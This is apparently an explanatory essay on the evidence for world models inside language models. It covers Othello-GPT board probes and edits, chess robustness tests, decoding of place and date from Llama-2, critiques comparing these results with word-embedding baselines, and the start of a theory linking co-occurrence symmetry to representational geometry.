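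Inconsistent answers may still come from a common map, and people give them too. *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026) gave people and language models everyday reasoning problems that ought to draw on the same world model, and found that changing a single word could make either group more or less accurate. Inattention and guessing didn't fully explain the people's errors. These results could mean that people also lack a unified model of such situations, or that people and language models both have one but don't always use it.

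GPT-4o, too, may hold several partial maps, or it may hold one map that it reads with different distortions for different questions. Researchers can't tell which from its outputs alone, because a sufficiently distorted reading of one map can look just like a second map. They could find out by changing a town's encoded position inside the model and checking whether the answers to both kinds of question shift accordingly.

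## The Othello board inside a network trained on moves

Outsiders can't edit a represented location inside a commercial model such as GPT-4o. This kind of test is much easier with board games, because researchers can train a small network themselves and know exactly what it would have to represent, namely which pieces stand on which squares.

The most studied case is Othello. Two players, Black and White, take turns placing discs on an eight-by-eight board, which starts with two discs of each colour in the centre. Each new disc must trap a straight line of the opponent's discs between itself and another of the player's discs, and the trapped discs change colour. Black might open at E3, which turns the white disc on E4 black. If White replies at D3, the black disc on D4 turns white. A disc may change colour many times in a game of up to 60 moves, so a list of moves doesn't directly show who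 holds each square.

### Training on moves and probing for squares

For *Emergent World Representations*, Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a network called Othello-GPT on 20 million games in which a program chose each move at random from the legal ones. The network had eight layers with 512 activations each, and a vocabulary of 60 tokens, one for each square except the four in the centre. Nothing in its input indicated that E3 is next to E4, or that there was a board. Its only task was to predict the next move, and because the moves were random, it could learn which were legal but not which were good.

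After training, the network's top prediction was an illegal move 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before training. To check whether it had memorised games, the researchers trained another copy without the quarter of all possible games that begin with C5, one of the four possible opening moves. The new copy had an error rate of 0.02% on test sequences it had never seen.

The researchers then trained 64 probes, one per square, to classify the square as black, white or empty from the activations. The error rates of linear probes never fell below 20%. Probes with one extra layer of computation misclassified only 1.7% of squares when they used activations from the network's seventh layer, compared with 26.2% for the same kind of probe on an untrained network. Always answering "empty" would have given an error rate of 47%.

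The untrained network is an important control because its activations also carry some information about the moves. If the probes could compute the board from any trace of the moves, they should have done well on the untrained network too. But the control doesn't rule out the possibility that the trained network holds a compressed copy of the moves, from which the probes compute the board. Melanie Mitchell raised this possibility, and she writes in *LLMs and World Models, Part 2* that it is why the result didn't impress her at the time.

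### Changing the represented board

Editing the activations gave better evidence. If the probes indicated a white disc on E6 partway through a game, for example, the researchers adjusted the activations in small steps until the probe for E6 indicated a black disc, then ran the next layer. That layer partly restored the original disc, so they repeated the edit at every later layer. If the network used this representation to choose its moves, its predictions should then be legal on the edited board, even where they would be illegal in the game it had received as input.

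They tested 1,000 edits that led to positions possible in a real game. For each edit, they compared the $N$ legal moves on the edited board with the network's $N$ most probable moves, and counted the illegal moves it included and the legal moves it missed. The average was 0.12 errors per case, compared with 2.68 without the edit. Each illegal move in the top $N$ displaces a legal one, so a faulty case has at least two errors. An average of 0.12 therefore means at most 60 faulty cases, so the network's top moves exactly matched the legal moves on the edited board in at least 940.

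In another 1,000 cases, no legal game could reach the edited position. Kenneth Li's essay for The Gradient gives the example of a board with two disconnected blocks of discs. The average error in these cases was even lower, at 0.06.

These edits are stronger evidence than a successful probe because they changed the output as the rules of Othello require, so the network uses the board rather than merely carrying it as a by-product. The impossible positions are also evidence against the idea that the network stores a table matching move lists to legal replies, because no move list leads to those positions and the table would have no entry for them.

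The researchers also changed discs in the network's representation of the board, one at a time, to find out which squares mattered for a given prediction. In the network trained on random games, a move's probability depended mostly on the discs that made it legal, which are the trapped line and the disc at its far end.

### Mine and theirs

Linear probes had failed on this network, which looked odd because researchers often find that networks represent properties in a way that a weighted sum can read. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, traced the failure to the labels. Linear probes worked on the same network when they replaced "black" and "white" with "mine" (discs of the player about to move) and "theirs" (the opponent's discs). A black disc is therefore "mine" when it is Black's turn and "theirs" one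 move later.

| Probe and labels | Accuracy at layer 1 | Accuracy at layer 4 | Accuracy at layer 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear: black, white, empty | 74.8% | 75.0% | 74.4% |
| Nonlinear: black, white, empty | 88.6% | 97.5% | 98.3% |
| Linear: mine, theirs, empty | 94.8% | 99.0% | 99.5% |

A short calculation shows why the original labels defeated a linear probe. Let $m$ be 1 if a disc belongs to the player about to move and −1 if it belongs to the opponent. Let $t$ be 1 if it is Black's turn and −1 if it is White's. The disc is black exactly when $m$ and $t$ are equal. Suppose that the network holds both numbers, and that a linear probe computes $am + bt + c$, which should be positive for black discs and negative for white ones. The two ways for a disc to be black require

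$$a + b + c > 0 \quad\text{and}\quad -a - b + c > 0,$$

and adding them gives $c > 0$. The two ways for it to be white require

$$a - b + c < 0 \quad\text{and}\quad -a + b + c < 0,$$

which gives $c < 0$. No choice of weights satisfies all four conditions, even though the network holds everything needed to name the colour. A probe with an extra layer can combine the two numbers, which probably explains why the nonlinear probes had worked.

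The failed probes' score fits this explanation. About 53% of squares are empty in an average position. A probe that recognised every empty square and guessed the colour of every disc would score about 76% (53% plus half of 47%), close to the 75% in the table.

The new labels also made editing simpler. Nanda and colleagues added one fixed list of numbers, taken from the probe, at each layer instead of adjusting activations step by step. Changing the owner of a disc this way left an average of 0.10 errors, compared with 2.72 without the edit, and erasing a disc left 0.02. This answers much of Mitchell's worry, since neither the probe nor the edit is complex enough to compute a board. She reports that she and some collaborators tried and failed to disprove the finding.

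Some of the network's attention heads, the components that bring in information from earlier tokens, draw only on every second move, so they separate one player's moves from the other's. This also suggests that the network represents ownership. The scheme makes sense in hindsight, because the network predicts moves for both sides and the rules are the same for each once the colours are swapped. A network that represents ownership can therefore use one set of rules for both.

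The network represented the board almost perfectly, but the first linear probes suggested that its representation was vague at best, because the researchers had described the board in the wrong terms. Nanda and colleagues call this the danger of "projecting our preconceptions". They imagine a network that computes gravity and contains a neuron whose value is the square of the distance between two objects. One could call this a nonlinear representation of distance, or equally a linear representation of squared distance, which is the quantity Newton's law uses.

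Researchers can also make the opposite mistake. If they keep redefining the labels until a probe succeeds, they will eventually find something in almost any network. The labels "mine" and "theirs" avoid this problem because they are simple, they work for all 64 squares, and the edits confirmed them independently.

### A board computed by many partial rules

The probes and edits show that the network represents the board, but they don't show how it computes that representation. In 2024, students in a training programme created by Nanda concluded that the network had learned a bag of heuristics. Mitchell describes one of their examples, a neuron that pushes the representation of B4, C4 and D4 towards one player if someone has just played A4 and B4 and C4 are occupied. Many such rules are sometimes wrong, and some contradict each other, but together they nearly always produce the right board.

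Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, searched for such neurons systematically by fitting a decision tree to each neuron. Each tree is a flow chart of at most four successive yes-or-no questions about the board and the last move. At layer 5, these trees accounted for more than 70% of the variation in activation for 913 of the 2,048 neurons. Replacing well-described neurons with their trees preserved most of the network's accuracy, while removing those neurons damaged it badly.

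They also switched off the neurons linked to one particular pattern that makes a move legal. Outside the central 16 squares, the move's probability fell below a hundredth of its original value in 7.7% of positions with that pattern. Where a different pattern made the same move legal, this happened in only 0.76% of positions. The effect is specific to the pattern, but in most positions the move kept much of its probability, so other mechanisms must contribute. The neurons that fit simple rules are concentrated in layers 5 and 6, where the network uses the board state to predict moves. According to Singh and colleagues, the earlier layers, which work out the board state, seem to operate in a more distributed way.

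Late in the game, the network may bypass its internal board. Nanda and colleagues compared the earliest layer at which the whole board was correct with the earliest at which the predicted moves were correct. From about move 30 onwards, the moves were sometimes correct at an earlier layer than the board, and this became more common as the board filled up. With few empty squares left, most of them legal, a simpler rule may be enough. But editing the internal board still changed the predictions in that half of the game, with 0.11 errors compared with 1.99, so any shortcut works alongside the board.

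The network is also least reliable at the end of the game. Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026) found in *From States to Dynamics* that the total probability it gave to illegal moves rose to 7.1% by move 58. This is compatible with the 0.01% error rate, which counts only the top prediction and is averaged over whole games. Nanda's probes also became less accurate late in the game, though it isn't clear whether the network needs the board less at that stage or fails to compute it.

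Whether a board computed in this way counts as a representation depends on how representation is defined. The definition by Li, Viégas and Wattenberg concerns the state the network holds, regardless of how it got there, so the colours qualify. The empty squares don't count as learned, because a square outside the centre is empty exactly when its token hasn't yet appeared, and that can be computed from the input with a weighted sum.

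The network's design also makes it unlikely to update the board one move at a time, as a person would. Nanda and colleagues point out that this would take about as many layers as there are moves, and Othello-GPT has eight layers for up to 60 moves. It has to work out the whole position in a few parallel steps, and applying many local rules at once is a reasonable way to do that. Finding no step-by-step procedure is therefore weak evidence against the network representing a board.

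Mitchell accepts that the encoding is causal but says nobody has shown that it is abstract or efficient. She compares it to Ptolemy's astronomy, which predicted the planets' motions fairly well by adding circles to circles. The rule about A4 applies only to those squares, so it would not help on a ten-by-ten board, whereas a person who knows Othello could start playing on the larger board at once.

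In *MetaOthello* (2026), Chawla, Hall and Lovato trained one network on both ordinary Othello and a copy of the game with scrambled names for the squares. The directions that encoded the board in the two games looked unrelated until the researchers applied a single rotation to the activations at each layer. Their similarity was then 0.98, where 1 is a perfect match. Random directions treated the same way reached 0.68. When the researchers gave the network an ordinary game and rotated its activations partway through, it predicted the matching moves under the scrambled names almost perfectly.

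Chawla and colleagues also trained networks on pairs of games with different rules, including one in which trapped discs disappear instead of changing colour. Probes fitted to one game could edit the network's internal board in the other nearly as well as that game's own probes. The internal board is therefore more than a set of patterns tied to particular tokens or to one game's rules. Every game in the study used the same 64 squares, so the result doesn't answer Mitchell's point about the larger board. The evidence supports the view that the networks have a real representation of the position, but that they produce and use it through rules much less general than those of Othello.

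### Other networks and a harder test

The original experiment used a single network, so its result might have been a fluke. Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models on Othello, including GPT-2, LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5. They found that all seven learned to play and to represent the layout of the board, and that the board features were highly similar across models. Some of the models, such as T5 and Bart, have one part that reads the input and another that produces the output, so the result doesn't depend on Othello-GPT's particular design. Yuan and Søgaard consider the agreement between models considerably stronger evidence than the original experiment provided.

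Othello-GPT's error rates were measured on typical games, which may never reach the positions where a network's rules fail. In *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, Balogh and Jelasity (2026) searched for such positions in chess. They trained 24 networks on six collections of games, using four training methods. On test games, the networks trained on the large collections made legal moves 99.75 to 99.98% of the time.

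They then had each network play Black against a program that chose its legal moves to provoke illegal replies. On each turn, the program played the move that maximized the probability the network would give to its most likely illegal reply. The table shows how often two of the networks, both trained only to predict the next token, eventually made an illegal move.

| How the opponent chose its moves | 10 million random games | 16 million human games | Human games, after 60 random opening moves |
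|---|---|---|---|
| Legal move that the network rated most probable | 17% | 29% | 35% |
| Random legal move | 67% | 11% | 50% |
| Move most likely to provoke an illegal reply | 97% | 38% | 86% |

All 24 networks had such failures. The network trained on human games looked much more robust until games began with random moves, which led to positions that people rarely reach. Balogh and Jelasity think it had seemed reliable because it predicted moves that were good, not just legal, which kept its games close to those in its training data.

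A network that made an illegal move 0.25% of the time, independently of the position, would make at least one in about 17% of 75-move games. The rates of 86 and 97% are far higher, so the errors must cluster in positions that an opponent can find. We would expect this from a network that relies on many partial rules, but a network with an accurate board could also make mistakes when it turns the board into a move.

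Balogh and Jelasity checked this with linear probes and found that the decoded board was often accurate when the move was wrong. They also had a second program choose moves to mislead the probes. In the networks trained on large collections of games, only 2 to 19% of the illegal moves that followed would have been legal on the decoded board. They then calculated which change in the activations would improve the board and which would improve the next move, and found that the two directions were almost at right angles. They conclude that in most of the networks the decoded board has no causal role in choosing moves.

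That conclusion is too broad, because the probes read only the last layer. By then the network has nearly finished computing its move, and a board still represented there may be left over from earlier computation. The Othello edits began in the middle layers, so later layers could still act on the changed board. According to *Emergent World Beliefs* (2025), other researchers have edited the represented pieces inside chess networks and shifted the move probabilities as expected. Repeating such edits in the middle layers of Balogh and Jelasity's networks, in the positions where they fail, would show whether the errors come from the represented board or from how the networks use it.

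### From board games to ordinary text

Othello-GPT is a counterexample to the claim that a network trained only to predict sequences can learn nothing beyond which tokens tend to go together. It learned to represent the state of the board and used that state to predict moves, although no token ever described it. A sceptic could rightly reply that the board is only a compact description of which move lists are legal, and that nothing connects the network to actual discs, but a sceptic who says this still accepts that the network learned the state behind the sequences.

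It is much less certain how far this carries over to ordinary text. In Othello, the position and the player to move determine which moves are legal, so learning the board is an excellent way to do the task, but no such small set of facts determines the next word of a newspaper article. Researchers also chose the wrong labels at first, even though they knew all 64 squares in advance. Kenneth Li notes in his essay that with a large language model, people know at best a small part of the world model they are looking for.

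Training data may matter as much as the task. Random games cover Othello's positions broadly, whereas text covers some things far more than others. Kenneth Li's group also trained a network on about 112,000 championship games, which are closer to text in this respect because the players chose their moves for a purpose. Its top move was illegal 5.17% of the time, and the best nonlinear probes misclassified about 9.4% of squares. Cao and colleagues mention later work in which a network of this kind predicted a move after one opening but rejected it after another that led to the same board. However, the championship collection was less than a hundredth the size of the random one, so comparing the two can't separate the effect of purposeful play from the effect of fewer games.

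Text also describes many situations, some of them fictional or false, while every Othello game follows the same rules. *MetaOthello* takes a small step towards the variety of text by mixing games with different rules. An opening can be legal under two sets of rules and lead to a different board under each, so the network has to spread its predictions over the moves legal in either game. Chawla and colleagues found that the network shared one representation where the games agreed and used separate ones mainly where the rules conflicted. They could also change which rules it applied to an ambiguous opening by editing activations in its middle layers.

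## Locations and dates decoded from Llama-2

Ordinary text describes many parts of the world rather than a single game board, so researchers who look for a world model in a language model must first choose which part to look for. Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, chose the locations of places and the dates of people and events, because both have exact true values. They studied Llama-2, a family of language models from Meta, and tried to extract a map of the world from the models' activations.

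### From names to coordinates

Gurnee and Tegmark assembled six collections of names and headlines. They ran each item through the network and saved the activation vector at the item's last token after every layer. Each vector had between 4,096 and 8,192 numbers, depending on the size of the model. They then fitted linear probes to these vectors to predict each item's latitude and longitude, or its date.

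With thousands of weights, a probe can easily fit accidents in its training examples. The researchers therefore used ridge regression, which penalises large weights. If $A$ holds the activations, $Y$ the true values and $W$ the weights, the fit minimises

$$\|Y - AW\|^2 + \lambda \|W\|^2.$$

The first term is the squared error of the predictions, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty on large weights. The table shows how well the probes predicted the values for items left out of the fitting. $R^2$ is the share of the variation in the true values that the predictions account for. A score of 1 is perfect, 0 is no better than always guessing the mean, and a negative score is worse than that.

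| Collection | Items | Predicted value | $R^2$, 7 billion parameters | $R^2$, 70 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Places in the world | 39,585 | Coordinates | 0.88 | 0.91 |
| Places in the United States | 29,997 | Coordinates | 0.80 | 0.86 |
| Places in New York City | 19,838 | Coordinates | 0.22 | 0.36 |
| Historical figures | 37,539 | Year of death | 0.79 | 0.84 |
| Songs, films and books | 31,321 | Release date | 0.79 | 0.89 |
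| *New York Times* headlines | 28,389 | Publication date | 0.56 | 0.75 |

The scores rose through the first half of the network's layers and then levelled off. More complex probes hardly improved them. A prompt that asked for the location barely helped either, so the network seems to produce this information whenever it processes a name. Putting ten random tokens in front of the name clearly lowered the scores.

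One version of Gurnee and Tegmark's paper concludes that language models learn "literal world models". The version that Barenholtz (2026) quotes in *World Properties without World Models* has the more cautious phrase "the basic ingredients of a world model". Gurnee and Tegmark say they conjecture, but don't show, that these ingredients belong to a larger causal model that the network uses for prediction.

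### Countries or coordinates

Gurnee and Tegmark point out that a probe might score well even if the network has much less than a map. Suppose one activation is 1 for places in Norway and 0 for all others, another does the same for Kenya, and so on for every country. A linear probe for latitude could give the Norwegian activation a weight of 64 and the Kenyan one a weight of 0. It would then put every Norwegian town at 64° N and every Kenyan town on the equator, and it would score very well. But the network would represent only which country each place is in. The countries' positions would be in the probe's weights, which were fitted to the true coordinates.

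To test this, the researchers fitted the probe with one country left out at a time, then applied it to that country. For each place, the error was the share of all predicted points that lay closer to its true location than its own prediction did. Random predictions would give 0.5. In the largest model, the average error rose from 0.07 to 0.16 when the probe had seen no places from the country. The predictions tended to lie in the right direction but not in the right position.

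If the network stored only separate country labels, the probe could only have guessed close to the mean for an unfamiliar country. The network must therefore hold something that neighbouring countries share. This could be a position or a label for a larger region such as Scandinavia. Gurnee and Tegmark call their result weak evidence for a learned map and accept that a hierarchy of such labels could explain it. They guess that the network uses a mesh of reference points at several scales and represents each place as a mixture of the nearest ones.

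Chen, Gan and colleagues (2023), in *More than Correlation*, compared countries without using a probe. They measured the distances between the activations for different countries in GPT-Neo, a small language model with 1.3 billion parameters. When they compared two countries with a third, the one geographically nearer to the third also had the nearer activations about 60% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Distances in the model therefore matched real distances only slightly.

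### Neurons and edits

Gurnee and Tegmark also looked for single neurons whose weights pointed in nearly the same direction as a probe's. They found some that tracked dates fairly well on their own, and others that tracked location fairly well for both cities and natural landmarks. These neurons are better evidence than the probes' scores, because nobody had trained them on coordinates. If a neuron's value changes gradually from west to east, the network itself has arranged places by longitude.

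They then edited one neuron in the smallest model. Its value had a correlation of 0.77 with the release dates of songs, films and books. They gave the network prompts that named a work and its creator and ended with "was written in 19", so that the next token would supply the decade. Holding the neuron at different values changed the predicted decade for all three works they tried (a song, a film and a book). Like the edits to the Othello board, this edit had a specific effect on the output, although three examples are very few.

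The location experiments only set neurons to zero. Zeroing one neuron made the network worse at completing statements about a town's climate type, and zeroing another had the largest effect on sentences about Europe. In a sentence calling Mount Etna one of the tallest active volcanoes in Europe, the probability of the word "Europe" fell to about a seventh of its original value. This shows that the network uses the neuron, but completing the sentence requires only the information that Etna is in Europe, so a network with regional labels and no coordinates would fail in the same way.

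Chen and colleagues adjusted GPT-Neo's activations for a city's name until a probe decoded a different location, and then had the network name the city's country. Edits that brought the decoded location closer to the true one raised accuracy by only 0.18 percentage points. Edits that pushed it away lowered accuracy by about 50 points, to nearly zero. The researchers think the network was already close to its best, so better coordinates couldn't help. However, an edit that pushes activations far enough from their usual values may simply disrupt the computation. Random changes had no effect in a related test, which gives the researchers' interpretation some support.

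The most specific edit moved Tokyo's decoded location to Buenos Aires. A separate classifier, trained to name the country from the network's last layer, then gave higher scores to Argentina and Brazil and lower ones to Japan, China and South Korea. Its answer was still Japan. The scores moved in the expected direction, so the network passes on some of the information the probe decodes, but most of the information that identifies Tokyo as Japanese must lie elsewhere in the activations.

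### Cities in the Atlantic

The map decoded from Llama-2 places a fair number of North American cities in the sea. Marcus objected that no competent person would believe dozens of cities lie far out in the Atlantic, and that a correlation between where cities are and what people write about them is no substitute for a map.

A network could have an internal map that misplaces some cities, just as old charts that showed California as an island were still maps. The errors may also come from the probe rather than the network. The probe minimises squared error, so when the activations are consistent with two locations, its best prediction lies between them. For example, if the activations don't distinguish Cambridge in England from Cambridge in Massachusetts, the best prediction is a point in the middle of the Atlantic.

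Even without ambiguous names, an imperfect fit tends to pull predicted locations towards the average location in the data, by roughly $1 - R^2$ of their distance from it. Suppose the average longitude is 10° E and $R^2$ is 0.91. New York, at 74° W, is 84 degrees from that average, so the probe would put places there about 7.6 degrees too far east on average. At New York's latitude, that is about 640 kilometres out to sea. We should expect misplaced cities like Marcus's from any linear probe that is good but not perfect.

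But the same reasoning weakens the case for the map, because the probe also helped to put the other cities in the right place. Ernest Davis, who has written a book with Marcus, suggested a better test, which is to ask the model for the distance between a city that the probe puts in the Atlantic and one that it places correctly. If the model uses the decoded map, its answer should be wrong by the corresponding amount. Davis would bet at very long odds that it won't be. Correct distances would suggest that the model doesn't rely on the positions the probe decodes. The test would work best with obscure pairs of towns, because the model may have memorised the distance between cities like New York and London.

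Davis also noted that the decoded longitude runs from −180 to 180 degrees, so two neighbouring islands on either side of the 180° line appear at opposite edges of the map. But the researchers chose that scale. In 2024, jacob_drori used the same collection of places to fit probes on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a later model from Meta, that predict three coordinates on a globe instead. The average error on places left out of the fitting was 535 miles (about 860 kilometres, or roughly the distance from Paris to Berlin), measured in a straight line through the Earth.

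The error would probably have been larger on the full collection of 40,000 places, because jacob_drori had first removed the roughly 7,000 whose country the model named incorrectly. The globe also doesn't resolve the question about countries, because a probe can assign three coordinates to each country label as easily as two. One reader of the post suspected that very simple models would give similar results because the names of nearby places often occur together.

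### The same probes on word statistics

Researchers found this kind of geography in text long before large language models existed. *Language Encodes Geographical Information* (Louwerse and Zwaan, 2009) compared the contexts in which newspapers mentioned 50 large American cities, then arranged the cities on a plane so that those with similar contexts lay close together. With text from the *Wall Street Journal*, positions on one axis correlated with longitude at 0.61, and positions on the other correlated with latitude at 0.32.

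The map was crude. When 28 students in Memphis marked the same cities on a blank sheet, the averages of their marks correlated with the true values at 0.81 and 0.83. But the program had never received any coordinates, so it couldn't distinguish north from south. A probe has an easier task because it learns from the true locations of thousands of other places.

*Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?* (Liétard, Abdou and Søgaard, 2021) found that language models contained only limited geographic information, though larger models contained more, and suggested that the models could have derived it from co-occurrence statistics. Gurnee and Tegmark replied that the largest model in that study had just 345 million parameters. Training on text also seems to improve the geographic information in networks that process photographs. In *Textual Supervision Enhances Geospatial Representations in Vision-Language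 Models*, Locatelli, Tonucci and colleagues (2026) decoded a photograph's location more accurately from networks trained on images and text than from those trained on images alone.

Barenholtz made the comparison on Gurnee and Tegmark's data, using the same probes and the same split into training and test items. He replaced Llama-2's activations with static word embeddings, which give each word one fixed list of numbers computed from the words that occur around it in a body of text. He represented each name by averaging the lists for its words, without running the name through a network. The average ignores word order, so it is the same for "New York" and "York New".

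The averages reached an $R^2$ of 0.50 to 0.59 for the coordinates of places and 0.42 to 0.57 for the year of death of historical figures, depending on the embedding. In his reproduction with the smallest Llama-2 model, the scores were about 0.88 and 0.78. So word statistics alone make much of the decoding possible, but the language model does considerably better.

The network's layers produce that advantage. A probe of Llama-2's input embeddings, averaged over all the tokens of a name, scores only 0.53 for latitude and 0.60 for longitude. An equally simple probe of the input therefore cannot recover the information that raises the score to 0.88. This meets the condition that Li, Viégas and Wattenberg set for calling a representation learned.

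Part of the advantage may come from working out which place or person a name refers to, which an average of word vectors can't do. Barenholtz therefore also tried vectors for individual Wikipedia articles, computed from the words around links to each article and from the articles it is linked with. These vectors exist for 89% of the places and 63% of the figures. The table compares all the methods on only those items, which are easier for every method. Pythia-2.8B is another open-weight language model.

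| What the probe received | $R^2$, latitude and longitude | Median error | $R^2$, year of death | Median error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of GloVe word vectors | 0.48, 0.55 | 3,480 km | 0.54 | 175 years |
| Average of fastText word vectors | 0.59, 0.62 | 3,038 km | 0.62 | 160 years |
| Vector for the Wikipedia article | 0.79, 0.79 | 2,448 km | 0.80 | 109 years |
| Pythia-2.8B activations | 0.77, 0.81 | 1,192 km | 0.74 | 124 years |
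| Llama-2-7B activations | 0.89, 0.90 | 758 km | 0.82 | 84 years |

The article vectors match Pythia on coordinates and nearly match Llama-2 on dates. Barenholtz doesn't present this as a fair comparison. Someone has already identified the right article for each vector, whereas a language model has to infer the referent from the name. The vectors also come from Wikipedia, which is the source of the places. He offers the results as proof that fixed word associations can be enough for such scores once the referent is known.

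A reader of jacob_drori's post pointed out that results like these allow either of two conclusions. Either word vectors obviously contain no world model, in which case decoding coordinates from a language model doesn't show that it has one, or decoding coordinates does show this, and word vectors contain a rough world model too. The second conclusion isn't absurd, since numbers that place cities roughly where they belong are somewhat like a printed map. But anyone who accepts it can no longer use the probes to argue that language models go beyond word statistics.

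In *Recovering Temporal and Geographic Signals from Language Model Embeddings*, Feuerstein, Klimkowski and colleagues (2026) subtract the embeddings of late texts from those of early ones to get a time axis, then rank other texts along it. They treat the fairly accurate order as further evidence that language models form grounded representations. As a control, they pick the early and late examples at random. This tests whether the order is noise, but not whether it comes from a timeline or from the vocabulary of each period. Barenholtz points out that researchers first developed such subtractions for static word embeddings.

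### The right country and the wrong place

The table also shows that similar overall scores can come from very different errors. Pythia and the article vectors have nearly the same $R^2$ for coordinates, but Pythia's median error is less than half that of the article vectors. Because $R^2$ depends on squared errors, Pythia's predictions must usually be close and occasionally very far off, while those from the article vectors are moderately off almost everywhere.

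Barenholtz next calculated how well a probe could predict location from the country alone. Assigning each place the average position of its true country, which puts Seattle and Miami at the same point, gives an $R^2$ of 0.96 for latitude and 0.97 for longitude. This is better than every probe in the study.

He then measured whether the probes ordered places correctly within a country. He subtracted the country's average from each prediction and each true value, and correlated the results. A predictor that uses only the country scores 0. Llama-2 scored 0.35 for latitude and 0.23 for longitude, Pythia 0.20 and 0.12, and GloVe 0.06 and 0.05. Most of Llama-2's advantage over word vectors therefore comes from finding the right country. We would expect that from richer word associations, because places in one country share a language, a currency and institutions.

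However, the scores within countries were low partly because the probe had to cover the whole world. Differences between countries make up at least 96% of the variation in the coordinates, so distinguishing places within a country barely improves the probe's overall fit. When Barenholtz removed everything that country membership could predict from Llama-2's activations, a new probe could no longer place anything on the world map, but its scores within countries rose to 0.55 and 0.53. Also removing what the static vectors could predict lowered these scores only to 0.46 and 0.39.

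The activations contain more detail than the first probe used. The American places show this too, since Gurnee and Tegmark's probes reached 0.80 to 0.86 on them even though a country label is useless there. Barenholtz didn't analyse that collection, however, and state labels may account for most of those scores. When Gurnee and Tegmark left out one state at a time, the error in the largest model rose from 0.12 to 0.19, still well below the 0.5 of random predictions. When they left out a borough of New York City, the error reached 0.43. Llama-2 seems to represent position at the scale of a state or region, but barely at the scale of a street.

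Every method fails when a whole continent is left out of the probe's training data. With each continent left out in turn, the $R^2$ for Llama-2 was −0.22 for latitude and −0.64 for longitude, which is worse than guessing the average position. The article vectors scored −0.03 and −0.68. These results appear to refute the map hypothesis, because a probe that had found the network's axes for latitude and longitude should still work on a continent it wasn't trained on.

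But the longitude result is weaker evidence than it seems, because a linear probe could fail even on a network that represented the globe perfectly. Suppose a probe learns to predict longitude from the three-dimensional coordinates of places on the equator, spread evenly from 20° W to 150° E. Longitude isn't a weighted sum of those coordinates, and the best linear fit would put a place at 90° W at about 35° E, an error of 125 degrees. Llama-2's median longitude error for the Americas was 152 degrees.

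Latitude is more informative, because on a globe it depends almost linearly on height above the plane of the equator, and the other continents cover nearly the same range as the one held out. If Llama-2 contained a perfect globe, a linear probe would therefore have predicted latitude well on the held-out continent. Its median error was instead 27 degrees for the Americas, 34 for Europe and 54 for Oceania, compared with 3 when the probe was trained on places from every continent. A linear probe therefore doesn't find one north–south axis that works everywhere.

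Barenholtz's similar argument about dates is less convincing. A predictor given each person's true century of death reaches an $R^2$ of nearly 1, and no method puts people in order within a century, with correlations of 0.14 at most. But a model that assigned everyone to the right century over nearly 3,000 years would have a good timeline. The near-perfect score follows from arithmetic, because dates spread evenly over 100 years typically lie 29 years from their average, which is tiny compared with the spread of several hundred years in the whole collection.

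The language models also did somewhat better with unfamiliar periods than with unfamiliar continents. Barenholtz divided the figures into five periods and left out each in turn. Llama-2 scored 0.19 and Pythia 0.11, while all the static vectors he tested this way scored below zero. Picking the right century from familiar ones can't explain this small advantage.

Barenholtz concludes that decoding accuracy, even on new names, can't distinguish a map from word associations. He doesn't claim that language models lack a map. He tested no model larger than Llama-2-7B, and his method can't be used to test interventions because static vectors have no later layers in which an edit could take effect.

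Newer models make similar errors in their answers. For *GPSBench*, Truong, Lau and Qi (2026) gave 14 models the coordinates of cities and asked which city was there. The models named the right country 59 to 97% of the time, but the right city only 1 to 23% of the time. When they got the city wrong, they still got the country right 80.4% of the time. The scoring exaggerates the gap between country and city accuracy, because it counts a neighbouring town as an error. But the models often named a world-famous city elsewhere in the right country, which suggests that they had located the country and then picked a city name associated with it.

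Truong and colleagues also asked models about directions between cities. Models tended to put Toronto north of Portland, Oregon, apparently because Canada is north of the United States, although Portland is nearly two degrees further north. They answered correctly when the question included the coordinates. People make this kind of mistake too. Louwerse and Zwaan cite a 1978 experiment in which participants misjudged whether Reno, Nevada, was further west than San Diego, California, and whether Windsor, Ontario, was further north than Detroit. In both cases, the position of the state or country is misleading. People who make such mistakes can still sketch a recognisable map of their country, so reasoning from regions when answering questions doesn't rule out having a more detailed map.

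## How word statistics produce circles, timelines and maps

Barenholtz found a rough map of the world in counts of neighbouring words, but his comparison doesn't explain how the map gets there. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026) give a mathematical explanation in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*. They start from three patterns found inside language models: the months form a circle, historical years form a rippled curve, and a linear probe can recover the locations of places. They argue that all three patterns follow if how often two such words occur together depends mainly on the distance in time or space between the things they name.

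The proofs cover only static word embeddings. Language models learn from whole sequences of text, so only experiments can show whether the theory applies to them.

### Measuring which words go together

Let $P_i$ be the frequency of word $i$ in a body of text, and $P_{ij}$ the frequency with which words $i$ and $j$ occur near each other, here within 16 words. If words occurred independently, $P_{ij}$ would equal $P_iP_j$. The normalised co-occurrence matrix is a table of how far each pair departs from that:

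$$M_{ij} = \frac{P_{ij} - P_iP_j}{\tfrac{1}{2}\,(P_{ij} + P_iP_j)}.$$

The entry is 0 for two words that occur together exactly as often as chance predicts, about 0.67 for two that occur together twice that often, and −2 for two that never occur together. A common word doesn't get high entries merely for being common, because the formula compares how often two words occur together with what their individual frequencies predict.

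In effect, embedding methods such as word2vec choose each word's list of numbers so that the inner product of any two lists (the sum of the products of their matching numbers) is close to the entry for that pair. Two words with a high entry therefore get similar lists.

The theory's main assumption concerns words that name points on some continuum, such as months, years or cities. If $x_i$ is the position of word $i$, then

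$$M_{ij} = C(\text{distance between } x_i \text{ and } x_j)$$

for some function $C$. January and February, for example, should have the same entry as July and August. Karkada and colleagues call this translation symmetry, because moving both words the same distance along the continuum leaves the entry unchanged.

### Four seasons on a square

A small invented example shows how a table of this kind turns into a shape. Suppose that each season has an entry of 1 with itself, 0.5 with the seasons before and after it, and 0.2 with the opposite season. In the order winter, spring, summer, autumn, the table is

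$$M = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0.5 & 0.2 & 0.5 \\ 0.5 & 1 & 0.5 & 0.2 \\ 0.2 & 0.5 & 1 & 0.5 \\ 0.5 & 0.2 & 0.5 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

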